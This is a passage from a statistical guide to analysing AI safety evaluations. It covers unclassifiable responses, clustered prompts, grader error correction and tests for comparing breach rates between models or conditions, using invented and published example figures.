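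If the chance that a response cannot be classified depends on the outcome itself, the outcomes are *missing not at random*, and no adjustment based on the recorded data is reliable. This would happen if a model became vague when it was about to breach.

Evaluators can test part of the assumption by comparing the unclassified fraction across conditions. That fraction is 60% in condition A and 40% in condition B, which changed the instructions. With 40 trials each, the gap could be chance, but it is a reason to read the responses before dropping any. Among Temkit's 84,088 responses, 9.71% of those with no earlier conversation were unreadable, compared with between 6.29% and 7.38% of those with one, a difference far too large to be chance in a sample of that size.

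Evaluators have to compare failure rates between the same groups whose results they want to compare. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same responses under twelve differently worded instructions. The program could not read 4.6% of the judgements, and the figure varied only from 3.6% to 5.4% between instructions, so Zhang considered the failures approximately random. But some of the six models whose responses were graded had higher failure rates than others, so the failures can still distort a comparison between models.

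Excluding unclassifiable responses could bias the results even if they make up the same fraction of every condition. In Temkit's study, 22.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers were unreadable, with no significant difference between conditions, and Temkit described them as missing roughly at random. But conditional answers are probably more common on items where a model is unsure, and across all the models the effect was about twice as large on those items. Excluding these answers could therefore remove equal numbers of trials from every condition and still drop the ones where the effect is strongest.

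### Grading a random subset by hand

Suppose a person draws 12 of the 24 unclassified responses at random, reads them, and finds 4 alarms, 2 breaches and 6 that are neither (invented figures, like the rest of condition A). There are now 16 alarms, 6 breaches and 12 unknown outcomes. The bounds become 40% to 70% for the alarm rate and 15% to 45% for the breach rate, half as wide as before.

Because the sample was drawn at random, it also provides evidence about the 12 responses that nobody read. A third of the sample were alarms, which suggests 8 alarms among the 24 and an alarm rate of 20/40, or 50%. The same calculation gives a breach rate of 8/40, or 20%. An exact calculation for sampling without replacement gives a 95% interval of 4 to 13 alarms among the 24, which corresponds to an alarm rate of 40% to 62.5% in these 40 trials.

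An interval for the true rate also has to include the chance variation between trials. Hansen and Hurwitz worked out the formula in 1946 for surveys that follow up a sample of the people who did not reply:

variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*) + *u*(*k* − 1) × *q*(1 − *q*) ] / *n*

Here *p* is the estimated alarm rate (0.5), *u* is the unclassified fraction (0.6), *q* is the proportion of alarms in the hand-graded sample (1/3), and *k* is the number of unclassified responses for each one graded by hand (2). The variance is 0.0096, so the standard error is 9.8 points and the interval is about 31% to 69%. Before the hand grading, it was 18% to 96%. If the person had read all 24 unclassified responses and found 8 alarms, the Wilson interval would be 35% to 65%.

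A person should read all the unclassified responses when there are only 24. Sampling is useful when there are thousands. Temkit had 5,965, and reading a random 300 of them would be enough to estimate the share that lean towards "no" to within about 6 percentage points. An error of that size would change the rate over all responses by only 0.4 points.

The evaluator has to choose the sample by a random draw, because picking the responses that look easiest to grade would bring back the original problem. Whoever reads them should not know which condition they came from. (Hand grades can also be wrong, which is a separate problem from missing ones.)

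### What recoding changed in three studies

Recoding unclassified responses can change a rate by no more than the unclassified fraction, so it matters most when that fraction is large compared with the effect the evaluator wants to report.

| Study | Unreadable | Reported effect | After recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 4.6% | Average swing of 11.5 points between instructions | 11.5 points counted as safe, 13.7 as harmful |
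| Temkit | 7.09% | Effect size 0.17 | Between 0.025 and 0.32 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2 of 43,200 | Framing effects of 8.4 to 29.3 points | Any effect changes by at most 0.17 points |

Zhang's measure is the gap between the highest and lowest harmful-response rates that the twelve instructions produced for the same model. Counting unreadable judgements as harmful widened this gap much more for some models than for others. The gap rose only from 25.0 to 25.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3, but from 6.4 to 10.6 for GLM-5, from 4.2 to 8.8 for MiniMax M2 and from 2.1 to 5.5 for GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1, the 3.4-point increase was larger than the original gap between instructions.

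Counting unclassified responses as harmful inflates the harmful rate most for models with few harmful responses. If a model has a harmful rate of 0.5% and the grader fails to classify 4.6% of its responses, the rate rises to 5.1%, about ten times as high. With the same share of failures, a harmful rate of 37.5% rises to 40.4%.

Zhang concludes that the main findings hold under either treatment, but the check has two weaknesses. The figures before recoding do not match the paper's main results, where GLM-5's swing is 18.6 points. They seem to come from a secondary analysis with three grading models. Zhang also recoded all the failures in the same direction, whereas the largest possible swing would come from counting them as harmful under the instructions with the highest rate and as safe under those with the lowest.

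Temkit recoded the unreadable responses in opposite directions, assigning one answer to those with no earlier conversation and the other answer to the rest. This is the right way to bound a difference, but the bounds are wide because the unknown fractions of the two conditions add up. In the invented data, the alarm rate is between 30% and 90% in condition A and between 40% and 80% in condition B, so B's rate could be anywhere from 50 points lower than A's to 50 points higher.

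The effect that Temkit measured kept the same direction across the whole range, but it almost disappeared at the low end. Temkit considers both extremes implausible because each requires every unreadable response to push the result the same way. The paper's main text describes 0.17 as the optimistic end of the range, but it is near the middle, as an appendix notes. The study is therefore good evidence that earlier verdicts have some effect, but much weaker evidence about the size of that effect.

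In the study by Chen and colleagues, the two unreadable outputs came from the same group of 900 trials. Counting them as taking the proposed action changed any effect by at most 0.056 percentage points, and counting them as not taking it, by at most 0.167. These figures add up to about 0.22 percentage points (2/900), the distance between the worst-case bounds for that group. Neither recoding changed the paper's conclusions.

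### The intention-to-treat rule

Clinical researchers have long used *intention-to-treat* analysis to handle a similar problem. Patients often stop taking a drug because it makes them ill or does not work, so leaving them out makes the drug look better than it is. An intention-to-treat analysis therefore counts every patient in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they took the treatment. A *per-protocol* analysis includes only patients who followed the treatment plan. Goel and Gurevych's engaged leakage rate resembles a per-protocol analysis because it leaves out refused requests.

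Under this rule, the denominator for each condition in a safety evaluation includes every trial the model began, even if it refused or left its response unfinished. If new instructions make the model refuse more often, the additional refusals are part of the instructions' effect.

Intention-to-treat analysis keeps every randomized patient in the denominator, but researchers must still decide how to count patients who disappear from the study. In trials of treatments to stop smoking, researchers usually count people they cannot reach as still smoking. A safety evaluator could similarly count every unknown outcome as a breach when claiming that breaches are rare, and as a non-alarm when claiming that alarms are common.

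Counting all unclassified responses as breaches is cautious for a single rate, but not for a comparison. The observed breach rate is 10% in condition A and 20% in condition B. Under this method, the rates become 70% and 60%, and condition B looks safer only because it has fewer unclassified responses.

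## Allowing for repeated prompts and grading errors

Condition A, the invented test, consists of eight prompts run five times each, so its 40 trials may not be independent. Graders also make mistakes. The intervals so far don't allow for either problem.

### The design effect

A model that breaches on its first run of a prompt will often breach again on the next. The evaluator therefore learns less about other scenarios from repeating a prompt than from running a new one.

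The *within-prompt correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials of the same prompt, counting a breach as 1 and anything else as 0. It is 0 if every prompt has the same breach probability, and 1 if each prompt either always or never produces a breach. With an average breach rate of 10% and a ρ of 0.5, a prompt that produces a breach on its first trial has a 55% chance of producing another on its second.

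Each outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of outcomes from the same prompt has covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The number of breaches in *m* runs of one prompt combines *m* of these variances and *m*(*m* − 1) of these covariances, so its variance is *mp*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. With independent trials it would be *mp*(1 − *p*). The repetition therefore multiplies the variance by

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

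The formula comes from survey research, where people in the same cluster, such as a village, tend to resemble each other. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* defines the design effect as the variance under the actual design divided by the variance under simple random sampling. Even a weak correlation can greatly increase the variance when clusters are large. In the paper's example, a survey with 30 people per cluster and a design effect of 2 has a ρ of only 0.034.

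Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative. With five runs per prompt and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 40 trials in condition A are as informative as about 13 independent ones. The Wilson formula does not account for clustering, as *Geostatistical analysis and mapping of malaria risk in children of Mozambique* points out, but an evaluator can replace *n* in the formula with the effective sample size. For a breach rate of 10%, this widens the interval from 4.0%–23.1% to 2.2%–35.7%.

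| ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | Breach rate of 10% (condition A, invented) | Alarm rate of 30% (condition A, invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 4.0% to 23.1% | 18.1% to 45.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 28.6 | 3.4% to 26.1% | 16.4% to 48.3% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 20 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 14.5% to 51.9% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 13.3 | 2.2% to 35.7% | 12.3% to 56.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 1.5% to 44.4% | 9.6% to 63.4% |

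When ρ is 1, the effective sample size equals the number of prompts, because the last four runs of each prompt only repeat the first run's result. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that measuring more than one patient in a cluster likewise has no advantage if they are all identical. Breaches and alarms can have different correlations, so the two intervals in a row may not both apply.

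Repeating the same prompts helps only up to a point. With a ρ of 0.5, eight prompts can't provide more information than 16 independent trials (8 divided by 0.5), however often the evaluator runs them, while 40 different prompts run once each provide as much as 40. In Miller's example, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes ρ one third. Asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, asking it four times halves it, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

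Without the results for each prompt, an evaluator cannot estimate ρ but can show how different values would change the confidence interval. *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use* surveyed students at ten institutions but did not record which one each student attended. It therefore recalculated its intervals assuming correlations of 0.01 and 0.02, which made the standard errors 16.4% and 30.7% larger.

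### Where the four breaches came from

With results for each prompt, the evaluator can use the data instead of an assumption. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add the products of deviations within each cluster to the ordinary variance:

SE² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/*n*²) × the sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) over all ordered pairs of different trials of the same prompt

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, and *s̄* is the overall breach rate. If trials of the same prompt tend to have the same outcome, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For repeated runs of one question, Miller suggests averaging the runs and calculating the standard error from the averages, which gives almost the same result.

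The *cluster bootstrap* works like the percentile bootstrap but resamples whole prompts. Each new sample contains eight prompts drawn with replacement and all five runs of each.

For condition A, the results depend on whether the four breaches came from four prompts or from one.

| Condition A (invented) | Four prompts with one breach each | One prompt with four breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ρ | about 0 | 0.75 |
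| Ordinary standard error | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Clustered standard error | 3.5 points | 9.4 points |
| Cluster bootstrap interval | 2.5% to 17.5% | 0% to 30% |
| Wilson interval with effective sample size | 4.0% to 23.1% | 1.8% to 40.4% |

If all four breaches come from one prompt, only one of the eight scenarios produced any breaches. The 40 trials then give about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the true rate over similar scenarios could plausibly be as high as 40%.

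Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three real benchmarks, and they were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. The largest ratio comes from a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Chandrahas, whose software library calculates clustered intervals, cites it as evidence about repeated sampling of the same item, but the ratio for repeated runs could be smaller or larger, depending on ρ and the number of runs.

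Both clustered methods are unreliable with only a few prompts, because their accuracy depends on the number of clusters rather than trials. Suppose 10% of scenarios always produce a breach and the rest never do. Eight random prompts will include none of the breaching scenarios 43% of the time. The clustered standard error is then zero, and both methods give an interval from 0% to 0%. Overall, the usual interval of 1.96 clustered standard errors on each side covers the true rate only 56% of the time, compared with 96% for the Wilson interval with an effective sample size of 8.

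Even 50 clusters may be too few if their sizes are very unequal. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) found that in such simulations, some bootstrap tests rejected a true hypothesis far more often than the intended 5%. Running each prompt the same number of times, as in condition A, avoids this problem.

The Wilson interval with an effective sample size is the better choice for a test as small as condition A. The estimate of ρ is very uncertain with only eight prompts, so an evaluator should show the interval for several values of ρ, including 1. The value 1 matters most when a run has no breaches, because such a run provides no information about ρ. If condition A had produced no breaches, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the breach rate would be 7.2% if all 40 trials were independent, but 31.2% if each of the eight prompts always or never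 produced a breach.

### These eight prompts or the scenarios they stand for

Whether the evaluator needs the design effect depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is its performance on all the questions of the same kind that the test could have contained.

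Likewise, for a claim about how often the model breaches on these eight prompts, chance variation comes only from differences between runs. The original interval of 4% to 23% is adequate for that claim, and if anything too wide, because it also allows for some variation from drawing different prompts. Most readers want to know how often the model breaches in the scenarios that the prompts represent, and a claim about that needs the wider interval.

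If one prompt produced all four breaches, the difference is large. Variation between runs gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for the average over these eight prompts, compared with 9.4 points for scenarios in general. (The 2.5 is somewhat too low, because the calculation assumes that a prompt with no breaches in five runs never produces one.)

Keller and colleagues also propose estimating generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form, the model is

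ln[*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)] = μ + *u*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the outcome on prompt *i*, μ is a general level for the language model, and *u*ᵢ is the effect of the prompt. The method assumes that the prompt effects follow a normal distribution and estimates how widely they are spread. A wide spread corresponds to a high ρ.

They tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. According to NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, as expected. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

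The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A set of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Performance varied more between questions on the table task than on the fallacy task, but answers to the same question were more consistent across runs. Repeated runs would therefore add less information about the table task than about the fallacy task.

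Difficulty is also hard to judge by reading the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for language models. An evaluator who writes eight prompts and thinks they are about equally tempting should therefore not assume that ρ is near zero.

The narrower intervals depend on the statistical model's assumptions. NIST notes that evaluators can partly check these against the data, but eight prompts and four breaches are far too few for that. Mixed models are more promising for tests with at least a hundred prompts.

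The distinction also helps in reading published intervals. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how often attacks on a model's safeguards succeed and reported a Wilson interval for each success rate. Their appendix sets *n* to 5,000, counting each of 1,000 prompts once for each of 5 random seeds. At a success rate of 50%, this gives a margin of ±1.4 percentage points.

This margin is fine for a claim about those 1,000 prompts. For a claim about harmful requests in general, the margin would be 2.4 points if ρ is 0.5 and 3.1 points if ρ is 1. The formula therefore understates that margin by a factor of up to 2.2 (the square root of 5), although even the corrected margin is small with 1,000 prompts.

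The number of prompts matters much more than the correction. Monteuuis and colleagues, discussing differences between seeds, refer to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set" in which one changed result moves the rate by 10 points. Ten prompts and five seeds make 50 combinations, with a margin of about 13 points if they are independent and 22 points if ρ is 0.5. An interval based on 5,000 would be far too narrow for a rate from ten prompts.

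### Correcting the rate for grading errors

A grader can miss real breaches and record breaches that did not happen. Its *sensitivity* is the proportion of real breaches that it records as breaches. Its *specificity* is the proportion of other responses that it correctly records as something else. If the true breach rate is θ, the expected observed rate is

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

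The first term is the breaches that the grader catches and the second is its false positives. Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader in condition A has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed breach rate of 10% implies a true rate of (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%. In 1,000 trials at that rate, the model would commit 59 breaches and the grader would detect 53 of them. The grader would also record 47 of the 941 other responses as breaches, so almost half of the 100 recorded breaches would be false, even though the grader is right about 95% of the time.

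The error is large because breaches are rare, so there are many more chances for a false positive than for a missed breach. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true breach rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out, (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity). For this grader that rate is one third, so the grader overstates any lower rate and understates any higher one.

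An alarm rate of 30% is close to that point, so if the grader is equally good at recognising alarms, the correction only lowers it to 29.4%. The alarm share changes more, from 75% to 83%, because the corrected breach rate is much lower than the uncorrected one.

With this grader, an observed rate below 5% would give a negative corrected rate, since false positives alone should produce 5%. Evaluators then report zero, but a negative value may also mean that they have underestimated the grader's specificity.

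When a test finds no breaches, the main concern is that the grader missed some. If the grader catches only half of all breaches, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the breach rate after 20 trials with no detected breaches doubles from 13.9% to 27.8%.

### Uncertainty about the grader

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by comparing the grader with people on a *calibration set* of hand-graded responses. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty of those estimates in the interval. With *m*₁ hand-graded breaches and *m*₀ hand-graded responses of other kinds, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

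[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁ ] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Suppose the grader correctly classified 95 of 100 non-breaches and 18 of 20 breaches in the calibration set for condition A (invented figures). The three terms in the brackets are then 0.00225, 0.00042 and 0.00002. The small number of trials is still the main source of uncertainty, and the specificity contributes far more than the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval from 0% to 23%. Like Agresti–Coull, it adds a few imaginary results to each count. Using the 13.3 effective trials instead of 40 widens the interval to 0% to 40%.

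At low breach rates, evaluators should therefore devote most of the calibration effort to non-breaches. Lee and colleagues' approximate rule gives a best ratio here of about six non-breaches for each breach. Those responses should come from many prompts, because a grader that misreads one response may misread others to the same prompt in the same way.

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 test responses and a calibration set of 200. The grader had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Ordinary intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the grader's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals had close to 95% coverage throughout. On real comparisons between chatbots, graded by GPT-4.1-mini, coverage was 95% to 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

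With so much uncertainty, people could often do better by grading test responses directly. Lee and colleagues compared using the same number of human labels to calibrate an automated grader or to grade test responses directly, assuming that the automated grader could process unlimited test responses. On the chatbot comparisons, none of the seven automated graders they tried was accurate enough to beat human grading alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Hand grading is the clear choice for condition A, because grading all 40 responses takes a third of the work of grading the 120-response calibration set.

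*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when the correction becomes unreliable. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity known as *Youden's J*, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The variance of the corrected rate is proportional to 1/*J*², so a grader with a *J* of 0.85 increases the variance due to the test sample by 38%, and one with a *J* of 0.3 multiplies it by about 11.

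A calibration set from one model may also be wrong for another. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Its *J* was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's, low enough that Mistral Large could have been guessing. In one of the two subjects Fiedler studied in detail, applying a single calibration to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

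Fiedler's simulations favour a different method, PPI++, which needs hand-graded responses from the model under test. It starts with the breach rate in the hand-graded sample and adjusts it using the difference between the grader's breach rates on that sample and on the whole test. Lee and colleagues object that such methods are biased if breaches are more common in the hand-graded sample than in the test, whereas Rogan–Gladen stays valid as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both.

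Both objections are correct, and they concern different shortcuts. An evaluator can satisfy the assumptions of both methods by drawing the hand-graded responses at random from the test itself. A random sample contains few breaches, so the estimate of sensitivity will be poor, but this has little effect on the result when breach rates are low.

### What happens when the grader changes

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured how much the choice of grader affects results from Garak, a widely used program that tests language models for vulnerabilities. They collected responses from three models in 25 categories of attack and graded each response twice. One grading used Garak's default graders, which mostly look for fixed words and patterns. The other used a language model, Grok-4.1, with general instructions on what counts as a successful attack.

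The two graders disagreed on between 1.3% and 97% of responses, depending on the category. They disagreed on more than 5% in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. To find out which grader was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, check the responses in those 22 categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with the default graders 72% of the time and with Grok-4.1 89% of the time, although it agreed more often with the default graders in four categories.

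The paper's abstract states that vulnerability scores "can vary by up to ±33% depending on the evaluator". The team calculated this margin for each category as 1 minus the rate at which Grok-4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2, not by measuring how much the scores changed when they switched graders. If two graders disagree on 33% of responses, their success rates can differ by at most 33 points, and only if every disagreement goes the same way. If one grader records successes that the other rejects in 18% of responses and the reverse happens in 15%, the rates differ by 3 points. The agreement rate for prompts about controversial topics was 59.5%, which by the same definition gives a margin of 40.5 points, larger than the maximum stated in the abstract.

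The disagreement rates are still good evidence that many of Garak's scores depend heavily on the grader. They are not enough to correct a score, because the Rogan–Gladen formula requires separate values for sensitivity and specificity. A useless grader can have high overall accuracy. For example, one that never recorded a breach would be 90% accurate on a test with a true breach rate of 10%.

The reference grades contain errors too. One of the researchers graded 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted the response as a successful attack and the researcher did not. If an evaluator calibrated another grader against GPT-5.2 instead of people, GPT-5.2's errors would carry over into the corrected rate, and the confidence interval would not account for them.

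## Comparing two models or two conditions

In an invented test, condition A had 4 breaches in 40 trials, and condition B, which changed the instructions, had 8 in 40. To decide whether the new instructions made breaches more common, an evaluator needs an interval for the difference between the two rates.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

The 95% Wilson intervals for the breach rate are 4.0% to 23.1% in condition A and 10.5% to 34.8% in condition B. These intervals overlap, but the rates may still differ. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists inferring no difference from overlap among the common misreadings of confidence intervals, citing Greenland and colleagues.

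Suppose condition B had produced 12 breaches instead of 8. Its interval would be 18.1% to 45.4%, which still overlaps condition A's. But the interval for the difference would be 2 to 37 percentage points, which excludes zero.

*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on household health surveys, states that if two 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, a formal test would find a difference at the 5% level, but if they do overlap, the test might still find one. Two intervals separate only when the gap between the rates is larger than the lower rate's upper margin plus the higher rate's lower margin. Requiring that gap is too strict, because both rates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If both rates have the same standard error, their intervals separate at a gap of 3.92 standard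 errors, but a gap of 2.77 is enough for significance at the 5% level.

### Newcombe's interval for the difference

Newcombe's method builds an interval for the difference from the two Wilson intervals. If *l* and *u* are the Wilson limits for each rate, the limits for the difference *p*_B − *p*_A are

lower = (*p*_B − *p*_A) − √[(*p*_B − *l*_B)² + (*u*_A − *p*_A)²]

upper = (*p*_B − *p*_A) + √[(*u*_B − *p*_B)² + (*p*_A − *l*_A)²]

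The lower limit allows for condition B's true rate being below its observed rate and condition A's being above, so it uses those two margins. For the invented breach rates:

1. The observed difference is 20% − 10% = 10 points.
2. The margins for the lower limit are 20 − 10.5 = 9.5 points and 23.1 − 10 = 13.1 points. The square root of the sum of their squares is 16.1.
3. The margins for the upper limit are 34.8 − 20 = 14.8 points and 10 − 4.0 = 6.0 points, which combine to 15.9.
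4. The interval runs from −6 to +26 points.

The new instructions could have reduced the breach rate by 6 points or raised it by 26. (Repeated prompts would usually make the interval wider still.)

*Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials* describes Newcombe's own comparison of eleven methods, mostly with samples of 5 to 50. His method had better coverage than any of the simple ones, but the comparison included no exact methods. The choice of method matters less in larger samples. *Confidence interval of risk difference by different statistical methods* recalculated the results of antibiotic trials and found a median interval width of 13.0 points with the Wald method and 13.6 with Newcombe's.

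Those trials were designed to show that a new drug is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. An evaluator who wants to claim that new instructions are safe needs the same kind of evidence, because failing to find a difference does not show that they are safe. To claim that the instructions raise the breach rate by at most 5 points, the upper limit of the confidence interval has to be below 5 points, and here it is 26. If the true breach rate were 10% in both conditions, the evaluator would need about 565 trials per condition for an 80% chance of supporting that claim.

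### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test asks how surprising the split of breaches would be if the condition made no difference. Conditions A and B had 12 breaches in 80 trials. If the instructions had no effect, any 12 of the 80 trials were equally likely to be the breaches, and the probability that exactly *k* of them fell in condition A is

C(40, *k*) × C(40, 12 − *k*) / C(80, 12)

The probabilities for *k* = 0 to 4 add up to 17.4%. A split at least as uneven in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.35. By chance alone, about a third of such experiments would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 and 8.

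The test is conservative in small samples because only a few splits are possible. With 40 trials per condition and 12 breaches in total, a split of 3 and 9 gives a p-value of 0.11 and a split of 2 and 10 gives 0.025, with nothing in between. A 5% cut-off is therefore effectively a 2.5% cut-off in this case. Averaged over all possible totals, with a true breach rate of 10% in both conditions, the test gives a false positive in only 1.7% of experiments, but it also misses more real differences than a less conservative test would.

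The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value for conditions A and B from 0.35 to 0.23. An evaluator should choose the version before seeing the data.

### Three completions against six

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

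| | Earlier checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 95% Wilson interval | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |

The observed success rate doubled, but Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −12 to +60 percentage points, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.37. The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 completions for a p-value below 0.05. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 42 attempts with each version, and slightly more with Fisher's test.

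With a flat prior on each success rate, there is a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint's rate is higher, so a p-value of 0.37 doesn't mean that the two checkpoints are equally capable. Ten attempts per checkpoint provide weak evidence of an improvement and almost no evidence about its size.

Other results make the improvement more credible. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. One completion shows that a model can do a task, whatever the sample size. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also describes the later version as much stronger, though it relies partly on AISI's tests. AISI could learn more from the same attempts by comparing the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for the earlier checkpoint. Counting only full completions treats an attempt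 that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 5.

The same caution applies to comparisons between different companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so its comparison with the newer checkpoint has the same interval and p-value. All attempts used one simulated network with no active defenders, so they can't show how much better one model is than the other at attacking networks in general.

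### How large a difference a test can detect

*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, states in advance that the smallest difference it could detect was about 43 percentage points with 20 trials per group and 19 points with 100 trials. Han therefore treats the 20-trial groups as descriptive only and bases comparisons on pooled groups.

Those figures are close to what the usual formula gives for rates near 50% and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences are detectable when one of the rates is low:

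| Trials per condition | Rates centred on 50% | One rate is 10%, the other higher |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 points | 39 points |
| 40 | 31 points | 26 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 15 points |
| 300 | 11 points | 8 points |

With 40 trials per condition, the evaluator has a good chance of distinguishing condition B's true breach rate from 10% only if that rate is at least about 36%. Distinguishing 20% from 10% takes about 200 trials per condition.

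Comparing two low harm rates takes far more prompts than putting an upper limit on one, so a benchmark can be large enough to show that two models are each fairly safe but too small to show which is safer. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided test, or 3,679 in a one-sided test. Showing that one model's rate is below 1% takes only 299 prompts, provided none of them produces a harmful response. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect the fall from 1% to 0.5% 23% of the time.

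### Using the same prompts in both conditions

If both conditions use the same prompts, the evaluator can compare outcomes prompt by prompt, so differences between prompts do not obscure the effect of the instructions.

McNemar's test does this for prompts run once in each condition. It uses only the *discordant* prompts, those that produced a breach in one condition but not the other. If the instructions have no effect, each discordant prompt is equally likely to have produced its breach in either condition.

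Suppose an evaluator runs each of 40 different prompts once with the old instructions and once with the new, and gets 4 breaches with the old and 8 with the new (invented figures). The result of the comparison depends on which prompts produced the breaches.

| Breach in both | Only with old instructions | Only with new instructions | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 prompts | 4 | 8 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
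| 3 prompts | 1 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 4 prompts | 0 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

In the last row, every prompt that produced a breach under the old instructions also produced one under the new instructions, and four other prompts did so only under the new ones. This row is much stronger evidence of an effect than the first, although the breach rates are 10% and 20% in both. The standard error of the difference is 4.7 points, compared with 7.9 if the evaluator ignores the pairing.

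Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test and found that the mid-p version performs well. They describe exact methods as overly conservative and note that approximate ones often produce more false positives than they should. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI models, notes that analysts often prefer the mid-p version for small and moderate samples. The exact version needs at least six discordant prompts to give a p-value below 0.05, and the mid-p version needs at least five.

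To compare conditions A and B, an evaluator can calculate the difference in breaches for each of the eight prompts and test whether those differences are centred on zero. McNemar's test doesn't fit the data as they stand, because each prompt has five runs per condition.

### Correcting for many comparisons

An evaluator who compares many models or conditions will find some differences by chance. With six independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. With twenty tests, it is 64%.

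The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false positives among the differences an evaluator reports. The evaluator sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 5% times its rank divided by *m*. That result and all those before it count as significant.

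For example, six comparisons might give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045, 0.20 and 0.60. Four are below 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first four are 0.008, 0.017, 0.025 and 0.033, so the first three remain significant, compared with only the first under Bonferroni.

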